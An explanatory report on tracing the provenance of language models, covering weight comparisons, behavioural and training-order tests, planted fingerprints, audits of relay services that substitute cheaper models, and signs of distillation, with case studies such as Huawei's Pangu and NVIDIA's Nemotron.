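One solution is to calculate something that doesn't depend on the order of the units. In the small network, multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives (2 × 3) + (−1 × 5) = 1 both before and after the swap. HuRef, a method from 2024, similarly compares products of a language model's weight matrices. However, Zhu and colleagues found other ways to alter a copy so that HuRef doesn't detect it.

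### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score means little until the investigator knows what score unrelated models would get. Zhu and colleagues estimate this by shuffling the hidden units of one of the two models being compared. Their null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. If so, the order of the hidden units in one model is unrelated to the other model, and any other order would have been equally likely.

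The tester makes, say, 99 copies of the first model, shuffles the hidden units in each, and measures how similar each copy is to the second model. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies more similar than the original) / (number of shuffled copies + 1)

If the original is more similar than all 99 copies, p = 1/100. The tester supplies the randomness, as with a canary, so the result is valid whatever data the models learned from. The two-unit network has only two possible orders, too few for a convincing result, but a layer with thousands of units has more than enough.

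The calculation assumes that the first model's random starting weights favoured no position and that training treated all positions alike. Both are true of the usual methods. It assumes nothing about the second model, so a developer can test a suspected copy of its own model without trusting whoever released the copy.

Very small p-values would take too many shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster test. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the set of pairs with the greatest total similarity. In a derivative, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an unrelated model, the partners should be in random order. The test measures this with a rank correlation, where *h* is the number of units:

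*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

If four units pair with units 1, 2, 4 and 3, the sum is 2 and *r* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A standard formula turns *r* into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. According to public documentation, 69 of these pairs are related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. For several derivatives of Llama 2, p was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that a computer's standard format can hold at full precision. One of these derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

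Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of the original Llama, which was trained from a separate set of random weights.

When Zhu and colleagues' tests reject independence between two models, the first may descend from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. The tests can't distinguish these cases.

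### Disguised and rebuilt copies

If someone shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning, the two models' units no longer pair up in order, and the test is likely to miss the copy. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. In most current language models, each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". A reordering should have to move both sets together to preserve the model's answers. The tester pairs the two models' units by their gate responses, then again by their up responses. Both pairings reveal the same shuffle if the model is a disguised copy, but they agree only by chance if it is unrelated.

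Nobody has proved that the results of this second test are valid p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. For all the related pairs, they were practically zero. The test still worked when the researchers tried to defeat it by replacing individual layers of a Llama 2 derivative with new ones twice as wide, trained to imitate the originals.

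The method also works on models of different sizes. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks supplied the smaller model's 28. They also found that the 8,192 hidden units in the smaller model's first feed-forward layer came from throughout the larger model's 14,336.

A change of vocabulary is another obstacle, which Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, is designed to handle. It starts with the embedding table, where a model stores a list of *d* numbers for each token. Models with different vocabularies still share many tokens, such as common short words. MDIR finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists for these tokens into the other's, and then the reordering closest to that rotation. The score *T* measures how well the two agree and has a maximum of *d*. Since there are *d*! possible reorderings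 to choose from, some agreement will arise by chance, and the estimated p-value allows for this:

p = *d*! × e^(−*T*²/2)

For *d* = 4,096, the formula gives a value below 1 only when *T* exceeds about 245, or 6% of the maximum. At *T* = 300, the value is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. MDIR made no mistakes on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognising related language models.

### Recovering a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues try to reconstruct the lineage of a whole collection of models. Their method, MoTHer, first sorts the models into families by the distances between them, then looks for the parent-child links within each family.

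Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For this, the researchers use kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of weights contains:

kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / (average of (*w* − μ)²)²

Here *w* is a weight and μ is the average weight. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. A set consisting of −3, 3 and six zeros has a kurtosis of 4, because the fourth power amplifies the effect of the two outliers. In their experiments, the researchers found that kurtosis rose during pre-training and fell during fine-tuning. They suggest that training on broad data pushes weights towards a wider variety of values, while a narrow task requires less variety.

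Suppose models A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. The closest pairs are A–B and B–C. If A has the highest kurtosis and all three are at the fine-tuning stage, A is the grandparent, B the parent and C the child. If B has the highest kurtosis, A and C are its children. For larger families, an algorithm finds the tree with the smallest total distance, after adding a penalty to every link that breaks the kurtosis rule. A large difference in distance can therefore outweigh a misleading kurtosis score.

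The rule is reversed for general training, so the investigator has to know which kind of training each model went through. The researchers applied the reversed rule to five versions of Stable Diffusion, which they treated as successive stages of general training. MoTHer recovered every link except one, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

Most of the other tests used families of small image classifiers that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In a collection of 105 models from five families, MoTHer got both the link and its direction right in 94% of cases. In one deeper family of 121 models, accuracy was 79%. Quantizing half the models barely changed accuracy, and removing 90% of the weights lowered it by four percentage points. However, a kurtosis score has no p-value, and a mistake about the type of training could make the parent look like the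 child. If two companies accuse each other of copying, release dates might be better evidence of which model is the parent.

### Merged parents, changed designs and millions of comparisons

MoTHer's family tree gives each model one parent, so it can't properly represent a merged model. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of image models, fine-tuned the results and compared them with three possible parents. For one merger, the average similarity was 0.85 to one true parent, 0.52 to the other and practically zero to the third candidate. They identified both parents every time, but they had only three candidates and used the simplest kind of merging. In practice, people can merge more than two models, in unequal proportions.

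Comparing weights can also fail when a model's design has changed. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares two models' weights in five ways, including how their token embeddings are arranged and how the size of the weights varies across layers, and combines the results into one score. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and it classified 107 of 111 correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. It found all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized copies. Its four errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary.

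The reported rates imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. One false match in 56 is too little evidence to establish an error rate, and even a low rate would produce many false matches across a whole platform. Help Net Security reports that, before opening the weights, the kit classes two models as related if their design specifications are identical, although unrelated models often share a design.

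Comparing every pair of the more than two million models on Hugging Face would require about two trillion comparisons. The calculations may be manageable, since Horwitz and colleagues computed all the distances in a simulated collection of 10,000 small models in 35 seconds on a graphics chip. Storing millions of models, some with tens of billions of weights, is a bigger problem. Cisco reduces the work by comparing a model with a database that initially covered about 150 well-known base models. This can show which family a model belongs to, if the database includes that family, but not which of thousands of derivatives was its immediate parent.

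### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the unnamed person who posted it claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

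Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model: some of its layers contain several parallel sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer can build such a model by reusing an ordinary model's weights and training further, which is called upcycling. HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu this way from Qwen.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examined four weight matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. It calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which doesn't depend on the weights' order. Each model therefore had four sequences of numbers, with one number per layer. Pangu's sequences had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 with Qwen's, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models studied scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

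Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, not by further training another company's model, The Decoder reported. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab's statement of 5 July acknowledged using other open-source code. Reusing code wouldn't make the weights similar in the way HonestAGI described. The GitHub analysis was later deleted, but an archived copy survived. Huawei was also responding to whistle-blowers, according to *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

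A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it may appear. Each sequence has only one number per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two sequences can correlate strongly just because they follow the same general trend. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling method can't produce a valid p-value here, because shuffling the hidden units leaves the standard deviations unchanged.

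Similar training methods might also explain part of the resemblance. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, whose models share training infrastructure and methods. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), a later study of more than 110 pairs, found that HonestAGI's measure gave high scores to models derived from the same base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. A closely related measure that also covered the feed-forward layers separated these last two groups better.

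Other evidence supports HonestAGI's measure. Zhang and Goldstein report that it was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench and identified 99.2% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%. Yoon and colleagues also checked it on a smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled, and the pattern remained. Pangu's feed-forward layers also resembled Qwen's. These findings make the accusation worth investigating, but LeaFBench is made up largely of ordinary derivatives, so it can't show how often the measure would wrongly match two large models from different companies.

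The correlation and Huawei's denial don't settle whether Pangu descends from Qwen. Pangu's vocabulary and design differ from Qwen's, but the matching tests described above can handle both differences. If thousands of individual units in the two models matched, similar training methods would be a poor explanation. Huawei could support its account by releasing early versions of the model, which should show a network developing from random weights if the account is true. Yoon and colleagues also accuse Huawei of fabricating its technical report. They say key staff probably knew, but comparing weights can't establish that.

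### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

The origins of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are better documented, so these models can be used to test the methods. In an August 2026 study, Chang and colleagues used Cisco's kit to compare the models' weights and VAIL's tool to compare their behaviour. Both companies sell such tools and were evaluating their own. The researchers counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models, and among its 100 nearest in VAIL's larger catalogue.

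| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen neighbours by weights | Qwen neighbours by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools ranked the three groups in the expected order, but their results differed for the models built on NVIDIA's own weights. These models had no more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but clearly more when compared by behaviour. One explanation is that they learned from text that Qwen had generated, which would affect their answers without giving them any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, because the two catalogues contain different models and each had only about ten NVIDIA-based models.

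The two groups also overlap heavily, which the averages don't show. In Cisco's comparison, the share of Qwen models among a model's 15 nearest neighbours ranged from 7% to 33%, both for models built on Qwen weights and for those built on NVIDIA's own. A buyer who found that five of the 15 were Qwen models could not tell which group the model belonged to. When models were compared by behaviour, at least one with documented Qwen ancestry had no Qwen neighbours. Several of the models are also variants of one another, so the study has fewer independent cases than models.

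### What would count as proof of descent

Cisco has published a standard of evidence for claims that one model descends from another. It accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Similar weights, a shared design or a similar name are not enough on their own. Chang and colleagues followed this standard and used NVIDIA's documentation to decide each model's ancestry. Names are a poor guide to ancestry. For example, NVIDIA trained one of the models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, but neither "DeepSeek" nor "Qwen" appears in its name.

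Derivatives usually resemble their parents, so a strong resemblance makes descent more likely, but how much more depends on what else could have caused it. Shared data, teachers or designs could also explain a high share of Qwen neighbours, but they are unlikely to explain a match between thousands of individual hidden units. Cisco's caution therefore suits neighbour counts and HonestAGI's correlation, but it seems too strict for results like those Zhu and colleagues obtained for Llama 2's derivatives. Even such results would not show which model came first or whether the developer had permission.

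The answer also depends on what "descent" includes. Cisco's standard includes formal distillation, in which a student model learns directly from a teacher, but not training on synthetic data alone. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related even if they share only their initial random weights. Anyone writing a licence or procurement rule that bans derivatives of a model would need to specify which of these it covers.

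All the weight-based methods require the weights of both models. If a company fine-tunes an open model and offers the result only through an API, outsiders can compare only its answers.

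## Can a model be recognised from its answers alone?

When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can still send it prompts and study the answers. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a derivative tends to answer many prompts as its parent would. But unrelated models trained on similar text also give similar answers, so a test of descent has to distinguish similarity inherited from a parent model from similarity due to the training text.

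### Measuring agreement against unrelated models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for developers who suspect that a startup has fine-tuned their model and is passing off the result as its own. The tester sends both models the same short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", and compares only the first token of each answer. The similarity is the share of prompts for which these tokens match.

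No particular share proves descent, because any two competent models will agree on many prompts. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which resemble the supposed parent in purpose but can't be ancestors of the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with the developer's model on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with one of the controls on 620. A standard test for the difference between two shares gives:

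z = (0.70 − 0.62) / √(2 × 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 3.8

Here 0.66 is the average of the two shares. If the suspect were equally similar to both models, the chance of a gap this large in the developer's favour would be about 0.00008.

With ten controls, the tester makes ten comparisons, and each could produce a chance result. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They report descent only if all ten pass.

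The researchers tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test reported were correct (precision), and the test found the parent of 80–90% of the derivatives (recall).

Using more prompts improved recall but not precision. In the larger of the two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test can detect weaker similarities, and some of these have causes other than descent. A small p-value shows only that the suspect is closer to the supposed parent than to the controls.

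The result therefore depends heavily on the controls. With four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% in the collection of general-purpose models but below 10% in the other collection, which included medical and coding models. Two coding models can resemble each other simply because both write code, and a tester who compares them only with general-purpose models could wrongly conclude that one was derived from the other. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model's answers to hide its origin.

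### Models with several ancestors

A test that identifies only one parent can't fully describe the ancestry of a merged model, or of a model fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a test that returns a set of ancestors, which may be empty.

The method measures each candidate's distance from the target model, for example as the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt and recalculating each candidate's average distance. If the closest candidate stands out at the chosen threshold, the method moves it into the set and repeats the test on the rest.

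If five candidates had average distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.62, the first round would remove the candidate at 0.30 and the second the one at 0.35. If the remaining three were too similar to separate, the program would stop and report the two it had removed as ancestors.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough prompts, the set includes every true ancestor in the pool with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face. When the pool held 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The researchers built these cases from chains of descent, such as a model's parent and grandparent, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find the two parents of a merged model.

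The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the result may still include unrelated models. Ruling those out as well requires every true ancestor to be closer to the target than every unrelated candidate. In the experiments, larger candidate pools increased the risk of including an unrelated model from the same family.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score" for a developer accused of copying. It averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the pool and was close to zero for the others. However, a high p-value means only that the test found no link, which could also happen if it used too few prompts or if the real parent was not in the pool.

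### Independent models that look related

Pythia is a family of open research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Two of its models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, come from separate training runs on the same collection of text, except that EleutherAI had removed duplicate documents for one of them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the outputs of several models with those of the first:

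| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Agreement on the next token |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuned copy | 82.1% |
| The separately trained Pythia model | 79.8% |
| Another fine-tuned copy | 77.1% |
| Ten models from other developers | 49–65% |

The separately trained model was more similar to Pythia 1.4B than one of Pythia 1.4B's own derivatives was. Nikolić and colleagues' test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two independent models, with the ten other models as controls. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the text collection both Pythia models were trained on, while the original test uses random prompts.

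Adding a control model trained on the same data could prevent such a false match, but the tester has to know that one exists. Such a control also raises the baseline, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that controls trained on very similar data can hide a real case of descent. The same uncertainty affects VAIL's behavioural measure, which found many Qwen neighbours for Nemotron models that have no documented Qwen weights.

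### A trace of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Language models remember recent training passages slightly better than earlier ones. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of old writing remain visible under the new. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so separately trained models normally get the same passages in different orders. A model derived from another should carry traces of the original's training order.

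To run the test, the developer samples *n* passages from its training record and obtains the probability the suspect model gives each one. The developer then ranks the passages by their position in training and again by their probability, and compares the two rankings using the rank correlation already used to match hidden units. The result, *ρ*, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

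If the suspect descends from the developer's model, passages from later in training should tend to have higher probabilities, which makes *ρ* positive. For example, suppose five passages, numbered by their position in training, rank 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 from lowest to highest probability. Only passages 2 and 3 are out of order, and *ρ* is 0.9.

Five passages can be ordered in 120 ways. Only the perfect order has a correlation of 1, and the four orders with one neighbouring pair swapped have a correlation of 0.9. The chance of a correlation of at least 0.9 is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

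This p-value is exact because the developer's shuffle made all 120 orders equally likely. If the suspect model has no connection to the training run, its probabilities would have been the same whichever order the developer had drawn. The model may have learned from the same passages, and some passages may be much easier to predict than others, but neither would make its probabilities more likely to match the order drawn. The order test for benchmarks relies on the same reasoning.

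With a large sample, nobody needs to list the possible orders. The tester can convert the correlation into:

*t* = *ρ* × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *ρ*²))

If there is no link, *t* follows Student's t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. A correlation of 0.02 is far too small to see on a graph. With 1,000 passages, *t* is 0.63 and p is about 0.26, which is no evidence of a link. With 100,000 passages, *t* is 6.3 and p is about 10⁻¹⁰.

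The actual correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, because a passage's content affects its probability far more than its position does. To reduce this noise, the tester can divide the suspect's probability for each passage by the probability from a reference model known to be independent of the training run. In one test of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a closely matched one.

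### How well the order test works

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, but their detailed tables contain seven higher values. Four of those seven were below or close to 10⁻⁵.

The test found little or no evidence of descent for the other three, whose p-values were 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. All three were fine-tuned from small Pythia models. Fine-tuning can therefore erase the trace, but in these cases it also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their parents.

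As a check, the researchers compared six models with Pythia training orders that those models had not followed, and all the p-values were above 0.1. The test also revealed what seems to be a labelling error. According to EleutherAI's documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on the text without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no link to the training order for that text (p = 0.91) but a very strong link to the order for the text with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

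Many commercial APIs don't reveal the probability of a passage the user supplies, but a tester can instead send the beginning of each passage and check whether the model produces the correct next token. One answer per passage gives a crude estimate, but the errors largely average out over a large sample. With 3 million passages and one answer for each, the p-value for an OLMo model was 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test with 8 million short passages would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

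### When there is only text to examine

A developer might suspect that someone is using its model to run a social media account. The developer can read the posts but can't send prompts to whatever wrote them. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two versions of the order test for this situation.

In the first, a program searches the training data for short runs of words that also appear in the posts. If the account uses the developer's model or a derivative, more of these matches should come from data used late in training. The researchers write that the method needs several hundred thousand tokens, but their results for an unmodified Pythia model suggest that it can need more. The median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. Few accounts publish that much. The researchers suggest using the method to estimate how much of a platform's text comes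 from a particular model.

The second version needs much less text but more computing. The developer returns to a saved copy of its model from shortly before the end of training and repeats the last part several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. It then measures how well the original and the retrained copies predict the posts:

z = (score of the original − average score of the copies) / (standard deviation of the copies' scores)

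The copies learned from the same data, so they should predict an unrelated author's posts about as well as the original does. A high z suggests that the text came from the original or one of its derivatives.

For very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens, or roughly 240 words. The researchers also used three existing versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose developers had shuffled about the last 1% of the training data differently for each version. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. These p-values are approximate, and they were unstable because there were only two copies for comparison. In the experiments with small models, the test lost its power after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

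### Who can run the order test

Both the query test and the text-only versions require a record of which passages the model saw and when. Anyone can run the query test for Pythia and OLMo, because researchers can reconstruct the order of the training data from what was published. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data, so only they could test for derivatives of their models.

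A developer that accuses a competitor could let a third party check the result by disclosing part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. It would also have to prove that the record is older than the suspect model. Otherwise it could query that model first and then invent an order that fits.

If the record is genuine, the test shows which model came first, because a model that existed before the developer shuffled its data couldn't contain traces of that shuffle. A comparison of weights can't show this. But the test identifies a training order, not a particular set of weights. EleutherAI used the same order for Pythia models of several sizes, and all of them gave strong results when tested against it. A developer that reuses an order would need other evidence to establish which of its models the suspect model descends from.

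### Secret prompts with fixed answers

A developer that plans ahead can plant a fingerprint instead, which helps because people don't always admit where a model came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes two cases that show why developers want one. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. Later that year, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew the model after admitting that they had built it from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit.

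The usual method is to choose unusual prompts, pair each with a fixed answer, and fine-tune the model until it gives those answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) sets three requirements for the pairs. Models not trained on the pairs should be unlikely to give the answers, the marked model should still give them after fine-tuning on other data, and adding many pairs shouldn't make the model worse. A developer with enough pairs could put different ones into each customer's copy and find out whose copy had leaked.

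A fingerprint can identify a model even if only part of it survives. If a developer plants ten pairs and an unrelated model has an independent 1% chance of giving each planted answer, the probability that the unrelated model gives at least five of the ten is about 1 in 40 million.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still erase most or all of the pairs. *KinGuard* (2026) tested two established methods, Chain&Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting, by training marked models twice on each of several collections of everyday instructions. This erased all the Chain&Hash pairs and made the Instructional Fingerprinting pairs unreliable. Merging a marked model with another quickly removed both kinds.

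*PREE* (2025) reports that the success rates of the same two methods fell close to zero after extensive fine-tuning. Its own method stayed above 50%, which would be strong evidence if unmarked models almost never gave the planted answers. *KinGuard* teaches the model a body of related knowledge instead of isolated pairs, and this method also lasted longer in its tests. But both papers compare their own methods with competitors', and neither shows which marks would survive a long chain of modifications.

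*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) argues that these fingerprints are fragile because they rely on a few memorised pairs, and easy to spot because the prompts are strange. It proposes spreading a statistical signal over all the model's answers on a chosen subject, much as a text watermark does. No planted fingerprint is dependable against a host that wants to hide a model's origin, because the host controls which prompts reach the model and which answers reach the user.

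The order test has an advantage here because it stays valid even if the developer publishes its training order, whereas publishing secret prompts would show others what to look for.

### Is a paid service running the advertised model?

Customers sometimes want to know whether a service is running the exact model they are paying for. Resellers known as relays offer access to many companies' models, and the customer can't see where a request goes. A relay could advertise an expensive model, send some or all requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference.

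*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to recognise a model by asking questions at the edge of its knowledge. Most models answer easy questions in the same way, and a model's answers to extremely obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. Between these extremes, there are questions that one model keeps answering the same way while others often answer differently. In a test of four models, each repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while the other three matched them only 44–79% of the time. The answers don't have to be correct, and a model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for a chemical is especially easy to recognise.

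The auditor first asks the official version of the model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. One question for GPT-5.4 was about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer was 126°C. The auditor asks each question several times under different settings and keeps the questions with stable answers. The auditor can also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way.

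Even the official model won't always repeat its answers, so the auditor asks all the questions again and counts the mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about 3 of its 224 answers, or 1.3%. To allow for luck in this small count, the auditor calculates an upper limit for the true rate with 99% confidence, which here is about 4.4%. The auditor then puts the questions to the relay and calculates:

p = probability of at least *k* mismatches in *n* answers, if each has a 4.4% chance of being a mismatch

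One relay's version of Sonnet gave different answers to about 30 of 224 questions (13.4%). The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a million, so the audit flagged the relay. Another relay gave different answers to about 12 questions (5.4%), which would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. These calculations treat the answers as independent, but the auditor sends the questions in groups of ten, so a temporary fault could affect a whole group.

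### What the audits found

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on 16 commercial models whose identity they knew. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price range. It missed 13 of the 85 in which the replacement was in a more expensive range, but a relay would have little reason to make such substitutions. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models, or in 28 further tests in September 2026. If those 44 tests were independent, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

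Relays may also add their own instructions or change a model's settings for legitimate reasons. The researchers therefore tested five models under six configurations, such as a customer support role or a higher temperature, and ran four other auditing methods for comparison:

| Method | Substitutions detected, out of 60 | False alarms, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 60 | 0 |
| IRIS | 48 | 6 |
| LLMmap | 46 | 19 |
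| ZeroPrint | 45 | 23 |
| MET | 60 | 29 |

MET compares the full distribution of two services' answers, so it reacts to almost any change in how a relay runs the model. The comparison of methods somewhat favours KBF, because its developers chose the tests and adapted the other methods to them.

A relay that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method detected 95% of such cases once the share of requests sent to a budget model reached 15–34%, depending on the models involved. When the replacement was in a similar class to the original model, the share had to reach 22–55%.

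The researchers then audited real relays, which they did not name. Across six platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 services:

| Advertised model | Services flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 3 |

Two of the four results for Opus were close to the threshold of 0.05, and at that threshold one or two of 28 honest services might fail by chance. But one platform's versions of Opus and Sonnet disagreed with the official models on 48% and 44% of the questions, which chance can't plausibly explain.

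Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The method flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. One would expect this pattern if relays saved money by substituting models. However, Fang and colleagues stress that a flag shows only that a service's answers differ from those of the official model, not why they differ. For example, a relay might have connected the genuine model to a search tool, which would also change its answers.

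The audits are cheap enough for customers to repeat. One audit cost $0.24 for Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing the questions for six leading models cost a further $7.07 in total. The auditor needs access to the official version of the model. The method can also fail if a relay recognises the questions and treats them differently, which the researchers try to prevent by generating new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

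An audit of this kind tests whether two services behave like the same model. It can't replace a test of descent, because it may flag a fine-tuned derivative of the advertised model just as it would flag an unrelated model.

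## Can one tell that a model learned from another model's outputs?

In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Its developer can start from new random weights and choose a different design and vocabulary. Comparing weights can reveal a disguised copy, but it would show no link between this student and its teacher. If the developer started from a third company's open model instead, the comparison would link the student to that model and not to the teacher.

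To train one language model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a developer usually sends the teacher many prompts, stores the answers and fine-tunes the student to predict each answer from its prompt. Any trace of the teacher has to be in what the student predicts and writes. A general resemblance isn't enough to show that the student learned from the teacher, because it can have other causes, as in Chang and colleagues' comparison of Nemotron and Qwen models.

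Developers also use other models to filter training text, read scanned documents and grade answers. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) argue in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* that such uses leave little or no trace in the finished weights. They say the same of training on synthetic data, but experiments with watermarks show that it does leave a detectable trace in some cases.

### Accidental exposure and mistaken names

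A model can learn from another model's outputs without anyone planning it. The web contains a lot of chatbot text, and developers collect it along with everything else. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks that a developer is paying people to do. Model outputs can also arrive inside a ready-made dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced some of the fine-tuning data of DR Tulu, a research model, through another project to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the models' own developers did not know about several of the links they found.

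A chatbot's claim to be another company's product is weak evidence that its developer deliberately distilled that company's model. A model can't look up its own training history, so it answers "Who made you?" by predicting a likely reply, and the wrong name can become the most likely one if enough copied conversations end up in the training data by accident. The name may also come from instructions that the service adds to each prompt, or from a relay that has switched models. The right name doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can remove the teacher's name from its answers before training on them.

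### Watermarks that pass into the student

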